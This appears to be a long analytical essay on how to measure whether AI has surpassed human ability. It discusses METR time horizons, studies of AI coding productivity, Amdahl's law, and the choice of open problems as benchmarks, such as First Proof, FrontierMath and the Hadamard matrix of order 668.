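*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about three and a half minutes. The paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

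METR cannot say how much more. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and since May 2026 it has warned that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Measurements of shorter horizons are uncertain too. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes when METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the values for recent models by up to about a fifth.

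A model with a two-hour horizon can do only some two-hour jobs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, so the human times are those of a new hire or freelancer rather than somebody who knows the project. When METR judged work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, the models did substantially worse.

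Even a perfect version of the measure could not show that AI can do things people can't, because every task on its scale has a human completion time. METR takes most of these times from people who finished the task, and the rest from expert estimates and trial runs. A problem that nobody has solved has no completion time, so it can't be placed on the curve. A model with a ten-year horizon would be able to do about half of the tasks that take a person ten years. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would leave open whether the model could do anything that people can't.

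### What faster coding produced

The best evidence about real work comes from programming. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) still described programming as the only task from which language models were generating economic value, and called even that controversial. Controlled trials had found that AI made developers 21–56% faster at isolated tasks, but a field study had found that it made experienced open-source developers 19% slower.

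*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the code.

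In the tenth month, the company's pull requests per active developer reached 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The share of the increase that came from AI is less certain. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could have been chance.

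Reviewing became the bottleneck because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments and more often just approved the change. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, but the study did not measure what the extra code was worth.

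Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

AI companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This share doesn't show whether people could have written the same code, and it is a poor measure of how much faster the work got. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored by the end of the study, while output per developer had roughly doubled. Output would have grown about tenfold if developers had kept writing as much code themselves as before and AI had added the rest.

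Other figures from inside the AI companies are larger but harder to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

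### Why the whole gains less than the parts

Part of the gap between code and finished software follows from simple arithmetic. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster the part becomes. Take a ten-week project with five weeks of coding and five weeks of other work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes half a week and the whole project takes five and a half weeks, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other work would still take five weeks, so the project could be at most twice as fast.

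The same formula applies to the results of Demirer, Musolff and Yang. A 180% increase raises activity to 2.8 times its original level. If coding were 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would make releases 1.3 times as fast, which is what they found. This is only a rough check, because activity is not the same as speed and 180% is the top of their range. The extra code may also have been less useful than the old.

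Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but faster coding can add to it. At the company He and colleagues studied, every additional pull request had to be reviewed, and the company could keep up only by letting software do much of the reviewing.

Cunningham and colleagues describe similar limits within AI research. If training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, and further improvement to the first hardly helps. Some parts can also only improve so far. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as fast. Progress may therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

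The law also helps in judging claims about whole projects. A project can become ten times faster only if at least 90% of the original work speeds up, and a hundred times faster only if at least 99% does. A large speed-up from beginning to end therefore leaves little room for an essential step that only people can do. That makes it much better evidence than a speed-up in coding alone, since even a tenfold speed-up in one component may have little effect on the whole.

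### When speed amounts to a new ability

The best counterargument is that a large enough difference in speed can change what is possible. AI-assisted programmers ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. Programmers know how to port software, which means rewriting it for a different language or system, but a large port can occupy a team for so long that the software's owners never start. If AI reduces the job to days, they get software they would otherwise never have had.

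This does change what people can accomplish, but it doesn't meet the working definition of a decisive advance, which requires that people have tried and failed, and nobody failed to port Bun. The obstacle to such projects is usually cost, which a bigger budget would overcome.

An employer can match a fast machine by hiring more people, but this is harder when the work cannot be divided. METR makes this distinction when it defines a task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is harder to split up, because each repair may reveal a problem that only makes sense to someone who followed the earlier ones. If a line of thought would take one person 200 years, no amount of hiring may be enough, because each successor has to relearn what the last one knew. A machine that completed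 it in a year would be doing something people cannot do. Nobody has a list of such problems, though, so in practice the test is again whether a machine can solve problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve for decades.

Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains an AI model, and with successive versions of Claude the improvement rose from about 3 times to 52 times. These figures measure how much faster the program runs, not how fast Claude works, so they reflect the quality of the solution. They also depend on how slow the original program was. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, though the same models often fail at complex debugging. A 40-hour working week is a much lower standard than years of effort by specialists.

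METR reports an estimated 700-fold improvement between 2019 and 2026 in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants have credited AI with five of the contributions, which together account for a fairly small share of the total improvement. Some people may have used AI without saying so, but its known contributions were modest on a problem where many people had already spent years looking for improvements.

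### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Demski replies to Tsvi that AI's speed can be decisive even if AI does not match human creativity. Systems with serious limitations might still take over enough of AI research to accelerate it, and that research could then remove the limitations. On this view, faster routine work matters because it could lead to more capable AI.

Cunningham and colleagues turned this idea into a model. Better AI makes researchers more productive, which leads to more efficient training methods, which produce better AI. They ask whether the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in other inputs, such as staff or computing power. In a simple version of the model, it is if

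return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is how much more efficient training becomes as research effort grows. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the researchers set this term at 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The effect of efficiency on this score is about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

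Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown any clear benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%, because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The loop would then have a strength of roughly 0.56. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold productivity gain.

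These estimates are very uncertain, and the 9% may be rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But better methods may need more computing power to be useful, and easy improvements may run out. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but could soon.

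A loop that passed the threshold would be strong evidence of something unusual. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, so an ordinary tool would be unlikely to produce such a loop. The achievement might still be narrow, because AI could become very good at optimising training code and at other work that a computer can check while improving slowly at everything else.

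### What would be strong evidence

Anthropic uses a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold. This is far harder to meet than doubling the number of pull requests, because it covers the whole process rather than one stage. By Amdahl's law, if nothing else changed, AI could double the pace only by speeding up more than half of the work.

The doubling would also have to come from AI, since more chips or a new training method can have the same effect as automated research. METR's time horizons may have gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every four in 2024, about 75% faster, before there was clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The doubling would have to be sustained because a growth spurt can look like a lasting change for several months. To use illustrative numbers again, suppose that a doubling with other explanations ruled out had a probability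 of 0.6 if the system had made a decisive advance in AI research and 0.1 if it had not. Observing it would raise the judge's probability of a decisive advance from 20% to 60%, while an ordinary gain in routine work would raise it only to 22%.

Outside AI research, the closest equivalent is an increase in the rate of discovery. A discovery is by definition something that was not publicly known, whereas a company can produce twice as much code without producing anything new. METR collected historical records from several fields to see whether the rate of discovery had changed in 2026. The rate rose sharply for security vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, of which METR could confirm 18 as AI discoveries.

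People had missed those flaws but may have been able to find them. METR notes that the increase may partly reflect how much money people now spend on the search. Counts of more serious flaws have generally risen less than counts of minor ones. Across all software, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%. However, attacks can come long after a disclosure.

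METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, even though researchers have announced many AI-assisted improvements. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of a change. METR finds this somewhat puzzling and says AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret.

Records like Stockfish's would make good tests, because people have been trying to improve the program for years and its progress is measured on the same hardware against a fixed opponent. If its annual gain rose from 50 points to 200 and stayed there for several years, without a matching increase in developers or spending, the rise would be hard to explain as faster routine work.

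## Choosing tasks with known solutions that people have not reached

A test of whether AI has passed human ability needs tasks that specialists have failed at, but somebody still has to mark the answers. Ideally every task would have a known solution that people have not reached. This sounds contradictory, because it seems that people can know a solution only if one of them has reached it. But "known solution" can mean several things:

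- The person who sets the task holds the answer, and the solver cannot look it up.
- An experiment or an exhaustive calculation supplies the answer, although nobody can work it out by reasoning.
- A proof shows that a solution exists without showing what it is.
- Nobody knows the answer, but anyone who is offered one can check it.

### Answers that the setter holds

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten research questions online with encrypted answers. Each question had come up in the research of one of the eleven, who had since found a proof of about five pages but not published it (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Many of the questions were lemmas, minor results proved on the way to a larger one. Because language models are good at searching the literature, the team wanted questions that a model could not answer by finding a published proof.

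The first batch had no grading scheme or official marks. Abouzaid and colleagues said it was not a benchmark, partly because ten questions were too few. A question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each attempt. People ran whatever systems they liked and discussed the results on a message board.

The team commented on the best answers from its own trials of Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for question 9 turned out to exist already. Tamara Kolda, who set question 10, thought the AI's answer was better than hers because it needed less computation, but she then found its main idea in an earlier paper. For question 1, ChatGPT cited a note on the setter's website as containing a detailed proof,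 but the note was only a sketch.

OpenAI tried an unreleased model on all ten questions and at first believed six of its answers were probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced this to at least five, after experts found that the answer to question 2 was wrong. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to vet, and that it could sometimes be hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

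For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems had 24 hours and no human help. Two or three specialists then refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it, and gave it one of four grades. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system.

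Each problem in the third batch was solved by at least one system. According to the results First Proof (2026) published on 14 October, ProofCouncil, a harness that calls several companies' models, got nine right for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra by itself got seven right for $36. Scores now ran from -1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct, so a system could lose points for a wrong answer. Anthropic's entry declined to answer five problems and got three right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

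These results are impressive, and contamination is a much smaller worry than with published problems. But they cannot show a decisive advance, because a person solved every problem first, often fairly quickly. In the second batch, the setters estimated how long their own solutions took. Problem 5, on equations with random terms, took three specialists four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth's problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, took him about two weeks, using a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it.

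A failure like the one on Guth's problem is informative because the system missed an eight-page proof that one person had found. Suppose a system that had decisively surpassed mathematicians would fail on such a problem 10% of the time, and a lesser system 50% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so a judge who had thought it 20% likely that the system had decisively surpassed mathematicians would lower that to about 5%.

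The overall score is harder to interpret because it depends on how the organisers chose the problems. In April, they tested the candidates for the second batch on several models, and those models solved none of the ten problems that were eventually chosen. Choosing easier problems would have produced higher scores from the same systems.

### Puzzles that are easier to set than to solve

A setter can also build a problem backwards from its answer. Anyone with a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. RSA encryption relies on this. In 1991 RSA Laboratories began publishing such products as a challenge. It said it had generated them on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so it knew that the factors existed but had no record of them.

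In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Factoring RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, by the same method would take more than a hundred billion times as much work, according to the usual formula for the method's running time.

A system that factored RSA-2048 on ordinary hardware would almost certainly have found a better method, which number theorists and cryptographers have wanted for decades. That would be very strong evidence. (A large quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but the credit would then belong to the hardware.)

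A failure would provide almost no evidence. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so a fast method may exist. If none does, the puzzle is as hard for a superintelligence as for anyone else. Suppose a system that had decisively surpassed mathematicians would still fail 99% of the time, while a lesser one would always fail. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99, and the judge's probability falls only from 20% to 19.8%.

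The same difficulty affects a proposal in *Measuring ASI*, a blog essay from February 2026, to have an AI write a test for people called "AI's First Exam". Human experts must be unable to answer the questions even with their usual tools, the answers must be easy to verify once revealed, and the AI must have the answer key. According to the essay, any system that could do this would obviously be an artificial superintelligence.

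With only those three rules, simple arithmetic would nearly be enough, since a program can multiply two secret primes and ask for the factors. The author noticed the problem and a few days later added a rule that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the key. One reader independently suggested requiring a different AI, or a new copy of the same one, to solve it.

The author also tried the exam on two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated a 20-word sentence, and the task was to reconstruct it from the words' initial letters, the total Scrabble score and the sum of the character codes. Many sentences would fit those clues, and only the model's choice made one of them the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a secret rule. When it came to reveal the rule, it wrote that the first word broke the rule and that it could not reliably serve as its own answer key.

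The extra rule fixes the exam but makes the answer key unnecessary. If the AI can find the answer from the question alone, and people can verify it, then the AI has solved an open problem. The essay's example of a good question is an unproven mathematical conjecture. The only part of the original idea left is that the AI picks the problem, which is a disadvantage because it can pick one that no person has tried.

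### Answers from nature and exhaustive calculation

Experiments can supply answers that don't depend on anybody's reasoning. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take a laboratory months or years. Since 1994 the CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has collected newly measured shapes before publication and asked teams to predict them from the amino acid sequence. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids are close to their measured positions. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a measurement.

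In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 at CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures. Specialists had competed for 25 years without coming close to that score on the harder proteins, and AlphaFold 2 succeeded on dozens of them in a single round. It therefore meets the working definition of a decisive advance for predicting the shapes of single proteins.

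The claim has limits, because laboratories could already find protein shapes by experiment and AlphaFold gave people a far cheaper way to do it. Its rivals also used computers, so it beat teams of specialists with their own software rather than people working by hand.

By the 2024 round, the contest had moved on to harder targets, such as large complexes and RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Predictions of RNA and DNA structures were generally poor, and the best came from groups of human experts using software. These failures are also hard to interpret, because a system may lack examples to learn from rather than ability. AlphaFold learned from more than a hundred thousand known protein structures, and laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures.

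An exhaustive calculation can also provide the key. An endgame table lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with a few pieces left. A program builds it by starting from checkmates and working backwards:

1. Mark every position in which the side to move is already checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a lost position for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a won position for the opponent.
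4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

Programs have completed chess endgame tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, more than 400 trillion in total. Some of the wins take over 500 moves, and nobody can explain why most of the moves are right.

People had studied some chess endings for more than a century and still got them wrong. From 1851, chess books taught that a knight could draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain formation. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, calculated that the bishops win, although it can take 66 moves. Thompson had earlier challenged Walter Browne, several times the US champion, to win with a queen against a rook whose moves came from a precomputed table. The first position could be won in 31 moves, but Browne couldn't win it within the 50 that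 the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and won on the 50th move.

Strictly speaking, a table like this meets the working definition for endings with seven pieces or fewer. It repeatedly finds wins that the best players sought and missed. But it does this by listing every position, which works only where the list is short enough to store, so its success is no evidence of what machines can do elsewhere.

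The tables are more useful as an answer key for other systems. A researcher could give a language model seven-piece positions, forbid it to consult the table, and count how often it finds a winning move. This would avoid Manheim's objection that experts cannot grade play better than their own. If the positions weren't in the model's training data, success would show that it had found a way to play these endings without the full list. Failure would be weaker evidence of inability, because there may be no way to find some of those 500-move wins without the list.

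### Proofs that a solution exists

Sometimes mathematicians know that an object exists but cannot produce it. The classic example comes from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Take 100 points, join every pair with a line and colour each line red or blue. Is there a way to do this so that no group of ten points has all the lines between them in one colour? In 1947 Erdős showed how to prove that there is without finding it:

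1. There are C(100,10) = 17,310,309,456,440 ways to choose ten points from 100.
2. Ten points have 45 lines between them. If a coin toss decides the colour of each line, the chance that all 45 are red is 2⁻⁴⁵, and the chance that all are blue is the same. The chance that they match is therefore 2⁻⁴⁴, or 1 in 17,592,186,044,416.
3. Multiplying the two gives the average number of single-coloured groups in a random colouring, which is about 0.98.
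4. A colouring can only have a whole number of such groups. If every colouring had at least one, the average would be at least 1. It is less than 1, so some colouring has none.

The same argument works for n points and groups of k whenever

C(n,k) × 2^(1 − k(k−1)/2) < 1

The proof does not identify a colouring that works. This hardly matters for 100 points, because an average of 0.98 implies that at least 1.6% of all colourings work, so a computer could find one by testing them at random. A simple rule does much better. Number 101 points from 0 to 100, and colour a line red if the difference between its two numbers leaves the same remainder as a square number when divided by 101, and blue otherwise. The result has no single-coloured group of even six points, and deleting any one point leaves a colouring of 100. Computers have since confirmed colourings of as many as 797 points with no single-coloured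 group of ten.

The unsolved problem is to find a rule that provably works this well for every number of points. The rule has to give the colour of any line quickly, since otherwise trying every colouring and taking the first that works would count. When the lines between n points are coloured at random, the largest single-coloured group usually has no more than about 2 log₂ n points. Erdős offered $100 for a construction within a constant factor of this.

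In 1981 Peter Frankl and Richard Wilson published a construction that remained the best for decades, but its guarantee was much weaker than Erdős's. Xin Li's construction of 2023 limits the groups to a fixed power of log n. That is a great improvement, but the gap can still be enormous. If log₂ n is 1,000, a random colouring usually has no single-coloured group much larger than 2,000, whereas the cube of 1,000 is a billion. (The cube is only an illustration, as the actual power depends on details of the proof.)

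A system that found such a rule would have done something specialists had attempted for more than 75 years. A lack of good colourings could not explain a failure, because for large n almost every colouring is good. But there might be no quick rule that produces one, so a failure would be weaker evidence against the system than a failure on a First Proof problem, where somebody already has the proof.

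Individual cases with a fixed number of points are weaker tests, because computer search may be enough to solve them. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes an April 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University on Ramsey theory, the field that includes Erdős's question. The team solved an open problem with code from language models, formal proof checking and SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once. Crediting the language models with such a result requires knowing how much of it came from the search.

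### Answers that nobody has

The remaining tasks are open problems for which people could recognise a solution. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 of them from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because they are hard to solve but comparatively easy to check. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a similar collection. The most famous example of a possible solution is a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

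Solving a problem that people have seriously tried and failed to solve is the most direct evidence of an ability beyond theirs. Since nobody knew the answer, the system cannot have been repeating it, unless the answer was in an old paper and had gone unnoticed.

Failure is least informative on open problems. A conjecture may be false, so that no attempt to prove it can succeed. Asking for either a proof or a disproof solves that problem, but both may be impossible. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Other statements may have proofs that are far too long to find. If a system scores zero on a list of open problems, it may be no better than the specialists, or the problems may be out of reach for everybody.

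In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. The two successes deserve more attention than the 66 failures. The 3% would be hard to compare with a human score, because the problems were open and specialists therefore had a score of zero by definition.

Problems of this kind take a lot of work to grade as well as to solve. The third batch of First Proof needed thirty expert reviewers for ten problems, even though the organisers already had a correct proof of each. When a problem has no known answer, referees have no such proof to compare a submission with. Writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, removes most of the grading work, but people must still confirm that the formal statement correctly states the problem.

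### A checklist for choosing tasks

A task is more likely to give useful evidence about a decisive advance if it meets these conditions:

- Specialists have tried to solve it and left a record. Published partial results are the best kind of record, because they show how far people got. The absence of a solution proves little by itself.
- Specialists care about the answer. This makes it more likely that good people have tried hard. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom selected the 68 problems from 652 on a website devoted to Erdős's questions, by their mathematical interest and difficulty.
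- Checking an answer is cheap. Otherwise wrong answers can pile up faster than experts can read them.
- There is good reason to expect a solution that somebody could find. A proof of existence helps, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can reach the object.
- Brute force is unlikely to be enough. If it is enough, success may show only that somebody paid for more computing.
- The designers choose the task before they see any results, and they report every attempt.

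The last condition is the easiest to meet and perhaps the most often ignored. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that most public evidence about AI and mathematics has a severe reporting bias, because people announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and any overlap with earlier work.

A general rule for Erdős's colourings makes a good task. Factoring RSA-2048 has a serious weakness as a task, although its factors certainly exist and are trivial to check.

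| Condition | A general rule for Erdős's colourings | The factors of RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts | A series of published constructions, each better than the last | Decades of published work on faster factoring |
| Importance | High, partly because of links to the theory of randomness in computing | High for a new method, almost none for the factors themselves |
| Cheap checking | Yes, if the proof is in Lean and people have checked the statement | Yes, one multiplication |
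| Reason to expect a reachable solution | Good, since almost every large colouring works and constructions keep improving | Poor, since there may be no fast method |
| Brute force unlikely to suffice | Yes, because the rule must cover every number of points | Yes on ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer would do |
| Chosen in advance | Yes, if the designer names it before running any system | Yes |

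The colouring problem's main weakness is in checking answers. A proposed rule could work on many examples and still fail on larger ones, so the system has to supply a proof as well. The formal statement would also need to be written carefully, since it has to define exactly what counts as a quick rule. Specialists could write it once, before the test, and use it for every system.

Factoring RSA-2048 is a bad benchmark because nobody knows whether the solution is within reach. If every system scored zero for the next fifty years, we still wouldn't know whether the systems were weak or the task was impossible. The task also allows no partial credit, because half-finished work on a factorisation usually reveals nothing about the factors. A designer could instead ask for a provably faster factoring method. That task would allow partial credit, and a success would be far more useful to number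 theorists than the factors of RSA-2048.

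## Building and scoring a set of open problems

Anyone who turns open problems into a benchmark has to decide where to find the problems, how to recognise a correct answer, how much computing to allow and what to report as the score. Three benchmarks differ in these choices.

| | FrontierMath: Open Problems | UQ | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Early 2026 | August 2025 | September 2026 |
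| Source | Mathematicians propose problems from their own research areas | Unanswered questions on the Stack Exchange websites | A specialist's selection from the open Erdős problems |
| Size | 14 at first, 50 by the end of July 2026 | 500 | 68 |
| Check | A separate program for each problem | Language models screen the answers, then people check them | A computer checks a formal proof |
| Budget | Four runs per problem, each with up to a million tokens of output | Left to whoever runs the model | One attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours |
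| Score | A list of the problems solved | Confirmed answers per model | Percentage of problems solved |

### Problems with their own checking program

Epoch AI pays the mathematicians who propose problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems to write up each problem's history, state the problem precisely for an AI system, and supply a verifier, a program that decides whether a proposed solution is correct.

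The mathematicians also estimate how many people have seriously attempted each problem and how long it would take to solve. According to Epoch AI's launch post, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the number of people ranged from 2–4 to 50–100 across the pilot's 14 problems. The contributors guessed that the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need between 1–4 weeks and 3–10 years for an even chance of success, depending on the problem, though they warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. Unsolved problems can therefore differ widely in difficulty, and one at the bottom of the time range may be no harder than some in First Proof, whose setters had already solved them.

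An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews the problems and places each in one of four tiers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the tier definitions, shown here with examples from the pilot.

| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | Build networks that prove a lower bound on a certain Ramsey number |
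| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were this good | Build surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points in a setting where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Major advance | A typical number theorist, say, would make time to understand the outline | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know | Give a method that decides whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once |

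Epoch AI tests leading models on the problems at about the time the models are released, and gives them Python, a command line and web search. In the first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but they made little progress on the open problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

Epoch AI removes a problem from the benchmark once it is solved, because later systems could look up the answer. It therefore reports which problems have been solved instead of giving each model a percentage score, and two models released a few months apart may be tested on different problems.

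### Why checking can be cheap

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Here is one of order 4, which means that it has four rows and four columns:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

The order of a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture is that such a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. Mathematicians found one of order 428 in 2005, which left 668 as the smallest multiple of 4 without a known example. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture*, an entry in an online collection of mathematical constants, gives the equivalent definition of a Hadamard matrix in terms of matrix multiplication.

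To check a proposed matrix of order 668, a program compares every pair of rows. There are 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs, and the two rows in each pair must agree in exactly 334 columns. That takes about 149 million comparisons of single entries, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds.

Finding the matrix by trying every possibility is hopeless. The grid has 668 × 668 = 446,224 entries with two choices for each, so there are 2^446,224 possible grids, a number with 134,327 digits. Mathematicians had also failed with cleverer methods, though by 2025 they had a near miss, in which the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements was always a multiple of 64 but not always zero.

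In August 2026 an Anthropic mathematician posted on X a Hadamard matrix of order 668, found with Claude's help. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes checking it on a phone with about 20 lines of Python that another AI system wrote. The matrix was correct, but Nechita points out that its entries reveal almost nothing about how it was found. Checking a solution can establish that it works without showing whether it came from a new idea or an enormous search.

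Some problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can test them all. For these, the solver must submit an algorithm, which the verifier runs on numbers for which nobody knows a construction and a search would take too long. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

Requiring a verifier also excludes most of mathematics. A counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would be a number that a computer could check, whereas a proof would be an argument about infinitely many numbers. Romik makes this point in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* and adds that even solving the hardest problems in the set would not mean that AI had surpassed people at mathematical research as a whole. Bloom acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at the kind of construction the benchmark requires.

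### Removed problems and moving goalposts

The benchmark grew to 50 problems by the end of July 2026, but Epoch AI also removed several along the way:

- In March it dropped a problem because no solution would have been worth publishing by itself. An AI had already produced one.
- In July it dropped the knot problem and one about surfaces with many singular points, because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.
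- Also in July, it dropped a problem about hypergraphs as not notable enough. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved it in March.
- In September it dropped a question about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which count certain patterns in algebra. Epoch AI was no longer confident that a counterexample existed that was small enough to check.

By mid-September, Epoch AI had provisionally credited AI in its changelog with solving the Hadamard matrix problem and had recorded a solution to the M23 problem. It also mentioned several problems solved by people directing AI, but gave no total.

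A hypergraph is a set of points together with a collection of groups of those points. For any choice of groups, one can count the points that lie in exactly one of the chosen groups. The hypergraph problem is to find, for a given n, the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to a group and no choice of groups gives a count above n.

Will Brian, who contributed the problem, and Paul Larson had a construction with k(n) points, where k(1) = 1 and

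k(n) = ⌊n/2⌋ + k(⌊n/2⌋) + k(⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down. For n = 15 the formula gives 43 points. The task was to beat the formula by a constant factor, with the improvement already in effect at n = 15, and to supply an algorithm that builds the hypergraphs.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution to the hypergraph problem from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian called the solution exciting and planned to write it up for publication. He had wondered whether the approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

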